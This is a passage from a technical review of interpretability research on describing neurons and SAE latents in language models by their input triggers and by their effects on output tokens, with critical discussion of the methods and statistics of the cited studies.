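Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a two-layer transformer on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁", and the model has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the five variables makes every clause true. The model is right 99.76% of the time.

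In the last feed-forward layer, only 34 neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues fitted a decision tree with at most four leaves to each of these neurons. The five variables have 32 possible assignments, and the trees can branch on whether a given assignment satisfies the clauses. One neuron fires if TFFFF (x₀ true and the other variables false) satisfies them. Another fires if FTTFF satisfies them, unless FFFFT or TTTTT also does.

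The team compared the trees with simpler rules that use only OR, such as "TTTFF or TTTFT works". A prediction counts as correct only if it gets all 34 neurons right. The trees fail on about 18% of inputs and the OR rules on 31%. If errors were independent across neurons, this would mean error rates of roughly 0.6% and 1.1% per neuron, so both kinds of rule predict individual neurons well, and the trees are clearly better.

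The ranking reversed when the rules replaced the neurons in the running model. The trees changed the model's answer on 1.3% of inputs, while the OR rules changed it on 0.3%.

The published lists of rules suggest why. Together, the OR rules cover all 32 assignments, so at least one fires whenever a solution exists and none fires otherwise. They therefore solve 2-SAT perfectly and disagree with the model only when it is wrong, about 0.24% of the time. The trees don't cover every assignment. For example, if TFTFF is the only solution, no tree fires, even though the model may still have enough weak activation across several neurons to answer correctly.

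So a substitution test can favour rules that are good at the task over rules that are faithful to the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues also had to insert an activation of 2 wherever a rule predicted firing, although they count 0.5 as firing. Without that boost, the trees changed the answer on about 25% of inputs and the OR rules on about 13%.

### Arithmetic in a general-purpose model

Rules of this kind also describe some neurons in larger language models, at least on a narrow set of inputs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the second half of the model were enough for it to complete these prompts correctly.

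They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and defined a set of rule types from the patterns they found, rather than fitting trees. A neuron might respond when the first operand is even, or when the result is between 150 and 180. A program then assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped by more than 0.6 with the prompts predicted by that type. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The remaining neurons had no clear pattern.

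A threshold of 0.6 isn't very strict. If the overlap is the share of a neuron's strongest prompts that fit the type, a neuron that ignores the first operand would score about 0.5 for "the first operand is even". The knockout tests are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues think the model still got many answers right because each prompt activates neurons of several types and some neurons don't fire on every prompt they should.

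They call the result a "bag of heuristics". No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but many slightly raise the score of 158. When the model got an arithmetic problem wrong, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less than usual, but there weren't fewer of them.

The rules apply only to prompts with two numbers and an operator. The study doesn't test whether the neuron for results between 150 and 180 also fires on dates, prices or text without numbers, so that description may cover only a small part of what the neuron does.

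### Where the conditions come from

In all these studies, people chose the conditions, and many of them already contain the result of a long computation. Whether D1 is "theirs" depends on who first played there, on every later capture that passed through D1, and on whose turn it is. The rule for C0 takes one line when the state of the board is given, but it has no short version in terms of moves, because someone has to replay the game first. The 2-SAT trees start even closer to the answer, since an input is satisfiable exactly when at least one of their 32 conditions holds. One arithmetic rule, "the result is between 150 and 180", assumes that the subtraction has already been done.

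The conditions can still be the right ones for describing a neuron. Singh and colleagues also gave their trees the board state that probes read from the model, and these trees did about as well as the others. The model therefore has this information, and a neuron in layer 5 can use it directly. The tree describes that one step in the computation but doesn't explain how the model worked out the board from the moves, and the trees do worse in the layers where most of that happens.

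Even in Othello, researchers didn't have the right conditions at first. Early linear probes looked for black and white discs and were wrong more than 20% of the time. They worked only when researchers switched to "mine" and "theirs". In Zhang's smaller model, the same change raises the best probe's accuracy from 75.5% to 98.0%. It matters for trees too. With black and white, the C0 rule becomes

(black to move AND C0 blank AND D1 white AND E2 black) OR (white to move AND C0 blank AND D1 black AND E2 white)

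This takes four questions instead of three, which is already the limit that Singh and colleagues set. It's also impossible to write if the list of facts omits whose turn it is.

Ordinary text has no agreed list of facts to start from. Researchers can use tokens, grammar and position, as in the yes-or-no tests on GPT-2's neurons, but those leave out most of what a text is about. When the training text comes from an artificial grammar, researchers can take the list from the grammar. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports latents that count how many expressions are still missing, and latents that fire when more than a certain number of brackets are open. It also reports latents for adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions in a simple fragment of English.

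*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses parts of speech to predict when frequently active latents fire on about 200,000 tokens of real English text. Single categories such as nouns didn't predict firing well. Combining nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group of "meaningful words" worked better, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers. For a yes-or-no condition, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 0.5. The combined group therefore predicts these latents better than chance, but far less accurately than the near-perfect rules in Othello.

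Nobody seems to have fitted decision trees to a broad sample of neurons or latents in a general-purpose language model. The closest attempt, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), studies attention heads. It uses a language model to write short programs that imitate where each head attends, and finds that programs can replace a substantial fraction of heads without changing the model's behaviour much. Unlike a decision tree, which depends on a fixed list of conditions, a program can define its own.

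A similar approach might work for neurons. A language model could look at examples that activate a neuron, suggest conditions such as "the text is a recipe", and label new text for those conditions. A tree could then combine the labels with tokens and grammar. But the labels would contain the language model's mistakes, and running the tree on new text would also require running that model.

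## Units that depend on distant text or on meaning

Two kinds of edit can show that a unit doesn't follow a rule about nearby tokens. The first keeps the end of a text and changes something much earlier. A rule that uses only the last ten tokens must make the same prediction for both versions, so if the unit fires on one and not on the other, the rule is wrong about one. The second replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning, for example by translating the text. If the unit still fires, a list of tokens from the original text can't explain why.

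### "Same as before"

Foote and colleagues searched their graphs for repeated tokens and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, as long as each is part of a repeating sequence such as "ab…ab". They connect it with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. After "abc…ab", for example, an induction head makes c more likely.

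N2G can store only the sequences it has seen. Suppose every word is one token and a training text contains "red fox chased the red fox". The path for the last *fox* is then "red fox [any token] [any token] red fox". A rule with variables would instead fire on the token at position t, written x_t, if some earlier position s satisfies

x_s = x_t and x_{s−1} = x_{t−1}

The table shows what each rule predicts for the last token of some new texts.

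| New text | Stored path | Rule with variables |
|---|---|---|
| red fox followed the red fox | Fires | Fires |
| red fox quietly followed the red fox | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| tax form and the tax form | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| red fox chased the red hen | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

With 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and N2G would need a separate path for each pair at each distance. That list would be finite, but a regular expression can do the same job in one line. In `\b(\w+ \w+)\b.*\b\1\b`, `\1` means "whatever the brackets matched", so the pattern finds any two consecutive words that occur again later.

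Foote and colleagues inferred the neuron's behaviour from its graph and do not describe testing this inference on new sequences. An easy test would use random pairs of tokens, repeated at various distances.

### Latents that expect a repeat

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran tests of this kind on a dictionary latent. They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, and in a small two-layer model they found a latent that fires when an earlier repetition suggests that *board* comes next. If a text contains "blackboard", the latent fires on the next *black*. The rule has one fixed token and one variable. It holds at position t if some earlier position s satisfies

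x_s = x_t and x_{s+1} = *board*

The team considered two other explanations. One was that the latent fires whenever the model predicts *board*. They tested this with a prompt about a classroom that ends with "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". The model confidently predicted *board*, but the latent didn't fire. It did fire when they added "with a chalkboard" near the start. Both prompts end in the same eleven tokens, so no rule based only on those tokens can correctly predict the latent's activation on both.

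On a repeating sequence of random tokens, the latent fired only where *board* was due to come next, which suggests that it does not respond to repetition in general.

On ordinary text, nearly all of the latent's strong activations fit the rule, but many weak ones don't. Kissane and colleagues attribute some of the weak ones to inexact repeats that their program doesn't recognise. In a million tokens, they also found 68 places where the rule held but the latent didn't activate. This count is hard to judge without knowing how often the rule held. If it held 1,000 times, the latent activated in 93% of those cases, but if it held 100 times, the latent activated in only 32%.

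The team read all 68 and concluded that *board* was an unlikely next token in each, often because the text gave stronger evidence for another token. In one piece of code, *on* comes before *Board* once and then before *Challenge*, *Offer* and other words. An exact rule would have to weigh these continuations against each other, much as an attention head weighs tokens.

The same dictionary has hundreds of similar latents. Kissane and colleagues picked out 586 that depend mainly on the model's induction head, about 5% of the live latents. For each one, they took the next token it boosts most and checked, in 200 texts containing that token, whether the latent stayed off before the token's first appearance and fired just before later ones. 450 of the 586 did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 of 500 control latents. That gap is far too large to be an accident, although the 60% threshold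 is lenient and the team calls the method crude.

These latents represent repetition inefficiently. An induction head uses one set of weights to compare the current token with all earlier ones, whatever the tokens are, while the dictionary has separate latents for different next tokens. Kissane and colleagues point out that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries if they have many such families of latents.

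Induction heads also differ in how much text has to repeat. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. In real texts where at least two tokens repeated, the team replaced one of them so that only the token just before the predicted one still matched. One head's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43. A rule for the first head therefore has to match two tokens, but one is usually enough for the second.

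Some rules combine a variable with a particular word. In one task, the text mentions "John and Mary" and later breaks off as John is handing someone some milk, and the model has to continue with *Mary*. Kissane and colleagues found latents that fire on the repeated name and depend on whether it first came before or after *and*. At the repeated name, they replaced the output of the two attention layers involved with the output from an altered prompt. When the altered prompt had different names and extra text in two places, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against zeroing the output. When the only change was replacing *and* with *alongside*, it kept 43%. The two words mean nearly the same thing here, so although the model uses distant text in this case, it still depends largely on the exact word.

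### Long contexts with simple rules

A rule can depend on distant text and still be simple. Another latent in the two-layer model is active inside questions that begin with *Which*. A program for it marks the ten tokens after *Which*, stopping early at punctuation. A third latent is active in texts about pets, and its program marks every token after the first *dog*, *pet*, *canine* or similar word. In both cases, the latent's strong activations mostly fit the program.

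The pet rule can easily get high specificity, because one mention of a dog makes it match all the text that follows. How often the latent is inactive in that text matters more. Still, "this word occurred earlier" is an explicit condition that can be checked without a language model. A skip-gram can express it, but N2G can't, because each of its wildcards stands for exactly one token.

Counting is another simple operation that token lists lack. Earlier studies had found neurons that follow a token's position in the whole text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also describes latents in Gemma 2 2B that follow the distance from the start of the current sentence or paragraph. All are active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper counts a latent as positional if the rank correlation between its direction in the model's state and the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last newline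 or the start of the text is above 0.4 or below −0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks, so some of these latents may follow position loosely.

A paragraph latent in layer 5 seems to respond to real paragraph breaks, which are harder to define in code than newlines. When the team added newlines purely as formatting, the latent behaved as before. A program that counts tokens since the last newline would have restarted its count at each added newline. The paper shows this for a single latent.

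### Latents whose topic changes with the text

The same paper describes latents that seem to stand for different things in different texts. They come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so one tends to fire where the other doesn't. Each fires on long stretches of text. In an article about a casino, one latent of a pair fires on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In a different article, one of the same two latents fires on text about healthcare and the other on text about a press conference.

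To see whether these directions affect what the model writes, the team gave Gemma texts of at least 400 tokens and generated three continuations of each: one ordinary, one with the model's state pushed towards the first latent, and one with it pushed towards the second. Another language model then judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's passages or the second's, or answered "unclear". For the eleven best pairs, it answered "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the passages came from the same text as the prompt, and 53–80% when they came from other texts.

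Part of that difference is automatic, because any continuation that stays on the subject will resemble passages from its own text more than passages about something else. The direction of the changes is better evidence. When pushing the state changed the judge's answer, the answer moved in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair and 76.5% for another.

Prose labels for these latents depend on which examples the labelling model is given. It described one latent as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" when given five passages from one text, and as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" when given passages from five texts. The team proposes that such a latent marks whichever topic is active, but can't rule out that it marks an abstract property that stays the same across texts and is hard to put into words. A token list couldn't capture either one.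 If the first explanation is right, a program would have to work out a text's main topics before it could predict the latent's activations.

### Words that set off "reasoning" latents

Other latents that seem to respond to meaning actually respond to particular words. Several groups have identified "reasoning" latents by comparing written-out reasoning with ordinary text and keeping the latents that fire more on the reasoning. But written-out reasoning also contains many phrases such as "let's break down". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether such phrases are enough to activate these latents.

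In the main experiments, the team studied 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and took the 100 latents with the largest difference for each. It ranked the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning text by how strongly they activated a latent on average. Then it inserted a few of the highest-ranked ones into 64-token passages of ordinary text. The insertion was usually three tokens, but the team also tried two two-token phrases or one three-token phrase. Some versions put the tokens at the start, others spread them through the passage or swapped them for existing words. For each latent, the team kept the version with the largest effect, measured as

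d = (average activation with insertion − average activation without) / standard deviation

where each average covers 500 passages and uses the highest activation in each passage.

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents had a d of at least 0.2. Of all 1,400 cases, 44% had a large effect (0.8 or more), 12% a medium one (0.5 to 0.8), 18% a small one (0.2 to 0.5) and 26% little or no effect. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 gives a random passage with the inserted tokens a 56% chance of activating the latent more than a random passage without them. With no effect, the chance would be 50%, and with a d of 0.8 it would be 71%.

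The results also depend on the model. In two Gemma 2 models, 43–56% of the latents had at least a small effect, but only 1–8% had a large one. The comparison passages had nothing inserted, so inserting random tokens in the same places would be a useful control.

For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the paper reports that inserting the tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens reproduced the highest activations much better than the typical ones.

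A separate measurement is the share of a latent's total activation on reasoning text that falls on its top 30 tokens. Depending on the combination, 30% to 78% of the latents had more than half their activation on those tokens. The results don't always agree with those of the insertion test. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, on mathematical reasoning, 90% of the latents responded to inserted tokens, but only 32% had more than half their activation on their top 30 tokens. So a few tokens can raise a latent's activation without accounting for most of it. A rule that lists a latent's top tokens can also have poor precision even when those tokens account for all its activation, as with a latent that fires on *need* only in "I need to".

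The team then ran a harder test on latents that had not responded to the inserted tokens, taking up to 20 from each combination, 248 in total. For each latent, they used Gemini 3 Pro to guess which pattern activates it and to write two kinds of counterexample, in up to ten rounds. The first kind was non-reasoning text that contained the pattern, which counted if it activated the latent at more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the latent, which counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.

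None of the 248 latents qualified as a reasoning latent. One in Gemma 3 4B fired on advice that tourists "first need to" cross a jungle to reach some temple ruins. Gemini described its pattern as an infinitive of purpose followed by words such as *first*, *then*, *must* and *need*. Another latent fired on "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" in a problem about Jane's stickers. It did not fire on a paraphrase that begins "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" and reaches the answer by the same subtraction.

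These are still surface patterns, though they vary too much for a list of three tokens to capture. A regular expression could probably match many of the firings. A latent's failure on a token test is therefore poor evidence that it responds to meaning.

The second test is also very strict, because a language model given ten rounds and five candidates of each kind per round can probably find a few exceptions to almost any description. Some of the paraphrases turn first-person working into a summary, which changes more than the wording. Directions for reaching a temple are a plan, which some people would count as reasoning. Running the same search on latents that clearly respond to a topic would show how many good labels pass this test. The team limits its conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison, and says that reasoning may be spread over many latents.

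### The same sentence in another script

Serbian helps separate meaning from tokens because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, each with a paraphrase that native speakers had checked. He ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE latents were active on the last token.

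The overlap between two sets of latents is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column gives the averages as counts, assuming each set has 15 latents.

| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap | Shared latents out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 13 |
| Wording | 0.63 | 12 |
| Language | 0.50 | 10 |
| Script, wording and language | 0.39 | 8 |
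| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 3 |

The last token is probably a full stop in most of these sentences. If so, a token lookup table would make the same prediction for all of them, and the latents that distinguish one sentence from another must depend on earlier text.

Changing the script is a weaker test of meaning than changing the language. A list of Latin-script words won't match Cyrillic text, but a program could convert the text to Latin script and use the same list. It would need a dictionary to match a Russian translation, and synonyms as well to match a paraphrase. This makes the overlap of 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase the most important figure for token rules. However, the shared latents could respond to something broader than the sentence's exact meaning, such as the topic of sport.

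Karne then looked at single latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and had a label about content, such as "Olympic athletes". At layer 53 of 62, they failed to fire on 7% of the English paraphrases, 15% of the Russian originals, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of those in Cyrillic. At layer 16, all four rates were between 15% and 21%.

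These rates limit the recall of any list of English tokens. Given 100 sentences of each of the four kinds, the latents at layer 53 fire on about 93 English sentences, 85 Russian ones, 74 Serbian ones in Latin script and 65 Serbian ones in Cyrillic. A list that caught every English firing and nothing else would have a recall of 93/317, or 29%, on all four kinds together, but 100% on an English test set.

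But a rule based only on meaning would also be wrong about a third of the time on Cyrillic, because it would predict firings that don't happen. The "Olympic athletes" latent fired on three of the four versions of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic one. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of language that the model saw most often in training. The order of the rates is consistent with this but isn't a direct test of it.

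Some of the misses may come from reading activations only at the last token, since a latent could fire on the Cyrillic word for "skier" and be off again by the end of the sentence. Karne also mentions that a more general latent may fire in place of the missing one. He chose the latents because they fired on an English and a Russian version, so the differences between languages are upper limits. This selection doesn't inflate the difference between the two Serbian scripts.

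### Three causes of failure

A low score doesn't show why a rule failed. The format may be unable to express the unit's condition, the examples may not have covered it, or the unit may have no single condition. These causes need different remedies, and different tests distinguish them.

The clearest evidence against a format is a pair of texts that the unit can distinguish but the format can't, like the two prompts that end in *chalk*. More examples won't fix this. The next step is to add the missing operation, such as a variable or a counter, and test the new rule on tokens that weren't in the examples, because a rule that has only memorised its examples will fail on them.

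If low recall comes from the examples rather than the format, adding examples in the same format should raise it. For a unit that fires equally often on 100 different tokens, a list's expected recall rises from 15% to 80% when it is built from 160 random firings instead of 16. For a repeated-sequence unit with a million equally common pairs, 160 examples give a recall of about 0.016%, even if the distance between the copies never changes. A list built from 16 examples does badly on both units, but more data is a practical fix only for the first, because the second needs a rule with a variable.

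Rebuilding N2G's graphs from 100 texts instead of ten would show whether a lack of examples explains their lower recall in later layers. It would do little to reduce false alarms, because new paths in a graph can only add predicted firings. False alarms caused by missing context would therefore remain.

A list of English words can miss a latent's firings on Russian text because it lacks Russian examples or because of the list format. Adding Russian examples may fix the first problem. To check for the second, a researcher could build the list from some languages and test it on one left out. If the latent fires on text in that language and nothing on the list matches, the list has no way to express what the languages share.

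A researcher can test for several conditions by grouping the examples by the tokens that matter in each and fitting one rule per group. The N2G neuron that responds to a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase would split into three groups, each with a short rule. A token graph can include all three rules, so this kind of neuron is harder to describe in one line than to represent as a graph. The main risk is that the examples leave out one of the groups.

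A latent whose topic seems to change can be tested by comparing a rule's predictions across texts. A rule fitted to the first half of an article should predict the latent's activations well in the second half and badly in a different article. If a rule with a variable for the current topic also works on new articles, the latent has a single condition that the original rule format could not express.

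Some units may fail all of these tests. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* accounts for less than half of the frequently active latents it studies, and suggests that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of several rarer features. No list of examples would be long enough to reveal a rule for such a latent, and it may be better to look for the rule in a different unit.

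## Units best described by the words they make likely

A rule on the input predicts when a unit fires but doesn't describe how the unit affects the model's predictions. For some units, that effect is much easier to describe than the trigger. For example, a neuron may fire after hundreds of unrelated words and still make the same next word more likely every time.

### From output weights to words

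A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final state by a list of numbers for that token. Call this list u(t) for token t. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the model's state, where w is its fixed list of output weights. If later layers leave this addition alone, it changes the score of token t by about

a × (w · u(t))

Vocabulary projection calculates w · u(t) for every token and reads off the highest and lowest values. It takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. For a dictionary latent, the latent's direction d replaces w.

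Suppose w · u(t) is 0.2 for *an* and 0 for *a*. At an activation of 5, the neuron raises the score of *an* by 1 relative to *a*, which multiplies the odds of *an* against *a* by e, or about 2.7.

The formula is approximate because later layers may react to the addition or cancel it, and a normalisation step rescales the state before scoring. Researchers check it on the running model by ablating the unit or amplifying it (steering). Liu and Deng ablated latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose projections picked out a group of closely related tokens. In the text that activated each latent most, ablation changed the score of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.02 to 0.13 points for comparison latents that fired at the same position but had no such group.

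### A neuron that fires before *an*

*An* is hard to predict because a language model must choose between *a* and *an* before writing the noun. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* traces this choice to a neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large. When a prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gave *an* a probability of 64%. With *lemon* in place of *apple*, it predicted *a*. The researchers copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one neuron at a time. Copying this neuron alone restored 50% of the original gap between the scores of *an* and *a*. Copying the whole layer restored 49%, so the other neurons in the layer added nothing overall.

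The neuron's strongest examples are tokens that come just before *an*. The invented texts below show why this makes an input rule so long.

| Text so far | Token the neuron would fire on | Noun that calls for *an* |
|---|---|---|
| She climbed the apple tree and picked | picked | apple |
| After two days of talks, the union and the company reached | reached | agreement |
| Fog delayed the flight by almost | almost | hour |
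| At the zoo, the keeper with the bucket of hay fed | fed | elephant |

A token list would contain *picked*, *reached*, *almost* and *fed*, and would wrongly predict activation on most other uses of those words. A token graph could store the words that matter in each text, such as *apple* before *picked*, but it would miss combinations it had not stored. The output description, "raises the score of *an*", covers all four texts.

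The neuron's output weights support this description because they match *an* better than they match any other token, and no other neuron matches *an* as well. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model's top prediction was *an* more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and always at the highest activations.

Some of these neurons promote more than one word. The researchers picked another neuron for its match with *though* and found that it also promotes *however*. They then searched for neuron-token pairs in which each is the other's best match. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation strongly tracked the prediction of the token. Those five are the most extreme cases in the model, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

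### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched GPT-2 medium systematically for such neurons. They ran their yes-or-no tests on the vocabulary projections of the neurons that recur across training runs and found three common patterns.

| Type | Effect on token scores | Example | Statistical signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a related set of tokens and barely changes the rest | Numbers from 1700 to 2050, mostly years | High kurtosis, positive skew |
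| Suppression | Lowers a related set and barely changes the rest | Tokens that contain an opening bracket | High kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | Raises tokens that begin with a space, lowers the others | High variance |

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values, and skew measures whether these lie mainly above or below the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. If a neuron raised 300 of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and left the others unchanged, its effects would have a kurtosis of about 165 and a skew of about 13. Lowering the same tokens by the same amount would give a skew of about −13. A neuron that raised half the vocabulary and lowered the other half equally would have a kurtosis of 1 and no skew, so only its variance could make it stand out.

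Gurnee and colleagues could calculate these statistics for every neuron in all five copies of the model because doing so requires no text. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, then the mix shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because GPT-2 uses the same lists of numbers to read tokens and to score them.

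Activating examples can be misleading for suppression neurons, which fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. A reader who saw a neuron fire repeatedly just before years would probably label it "predicts years", even though it makes years less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could. They base this on the neurons' weights and firing patterns, and removing whole groups of the neurons would test it more directly.

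The same mismatch occurs in dictionary latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients used to select latents with the measured effects of steering those latents. Among the latents with the largest coefficients, the coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

### Token detectors that suppress their own token

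The token detectors that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT have simple input rules but surprising effects. The neuron in layer 5 of OPT-66B that detects *weather* promotes *patterns* and *conditions*, which often follow that word, and suppresses *weather* itself. One of the neurons that detect *school* promotes *district*, *girl* and *boy*, and suppresses *school*, *schools* and *School*.

More than 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that trigger them, compared with about 50% if the weights were unrelated to the trigger. Voita and colleagues explain that the model's state starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one. These neurons seem to remove the current token from the state directly, whereas researchers had assumed that later additions gradually obscure it.

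The detectors are all in the first half of the network, where vocabulary projection is less reliable because many layers still follow. One could test the explanation by ablating the detectors and measuring how well a probe can still read the current token from later layers. Whatever the result, a complete description of the *weather* neuron needs to include both its trigger and the words it promotes, because they are different.

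### Labels from inputs and from outputs

Most automatic labels for units come from activating texts alone. *Automating interpretability with agents* points out that Delphi, a widely used labelling program, doesn't examine the tokens a latent promotes, and so misses latents that are better explained by their output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured what such labels lose. They gave a language model one of three kinds of evidence about each unit and asked for a description:

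- the texts that activate the unit most;
- the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection;
- the tokens whose scores change most when the unit is amplified on 32 random pieces of text.

The researchers tested 9,600 latents from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit and two random others, and a language model had to pick which unit's texts matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

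Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from output evidence did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 points. Labels from combined evidence usually beat labels from any single kind on both tests. For Gemma, the gain over the best single kind was 6 to 10 points.

The input test is lenient because a description passes if it raises the average activation slightly, even if the unit also fires on much other text. The scores therefore give little evidence of precision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

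They then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma latents that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the other 23%, the labels covered different aspects that made sense together. One of these latents fires on text about business and competition, and it promotes the word *war*. Only the combination of its two labels suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

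The tokens a latent promotes can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents for which a public database had no activating text, and built about 1,600 prompts for each from its output descriptions and tokens. Among latents for the model's running state, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of those for feed-forward layers. In nearly three quarters of these successes, the prompt was just the start-of-text marker and one token. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how much the output evidence helped.

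A mixed neuron can promote several unrelated groups of tokens, which makes its projection hard to read. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such neurons by searching for high-kurtosis directions close to the neuron's weights. After finding one, the method masks its main tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. The directions it found in neurons' input weights had descriptions that led to significantly stronger activating sentences in 46% to 71% of cases, compared with 33% to 49% for directions taken from SAEs. In head-to-head comparisons, neuron descriptions that combined all the directions won two to three times as often as labels based on activating texts.

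### Choosing latents for steering

The distinction matters most to people who want to change what a model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 highest-scoring tokens in its vocabulary projection. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20.

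For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent on the prompt "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. With p for its probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, they calculated

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtracted the same quantity without amplification. When the token ranks near the top, the score is close to its probability.

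In a sample of 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high in the first half of each network and output scores were high in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both. Few latents scored high on both.

Two latents show the difference. The first, in layer 8, fires on *primary* and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write *school* repeatedly, as if the previous word had been *primary*. The second, in layer 22, has *hair* at the top of its projection, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

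Across all latents, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. This increase is partly circular, because the output score and the token count both measure whether amplifying a latent makes the model produce tokens from its list.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test because a language model scores the text on whether it covers the concept, reads well and follows the instructions. The table shows average scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

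| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improved scores two to three times over the published ones, but compared with their own rerun, it multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The benchmark has one latent per concept, so the filter also seems to drop the hardest concepts, which the other methods' averages include. Output scores still help to find latents worth steering, but asking the model works much better.

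The input score is also flawed because it compares the tokens a latent fires on with the tokens it promotes. A perfect detector of *weather* that promotes only *patterns* and *conditions* would score 0. Liu and Deng avoid this by projecting the weights each latent uses to read the model's state onto the input tokens, and the weights it uses to write to that state onto the output tokens. In both cases, they count a latent as tied to tokens if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar meanings and stand out clearly from the rest.

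In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of latents tied to input tokens starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. The share tied to output tokens starts near zero and exceeds 50% in the last layer. In Gemma 2, both shares are high at the start and the end and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same vector for each token at input and output, so an early latent that represents *primary* also appears to promote it. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection, but the trends held when they varied the thresholds.

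### What an output description leaves out

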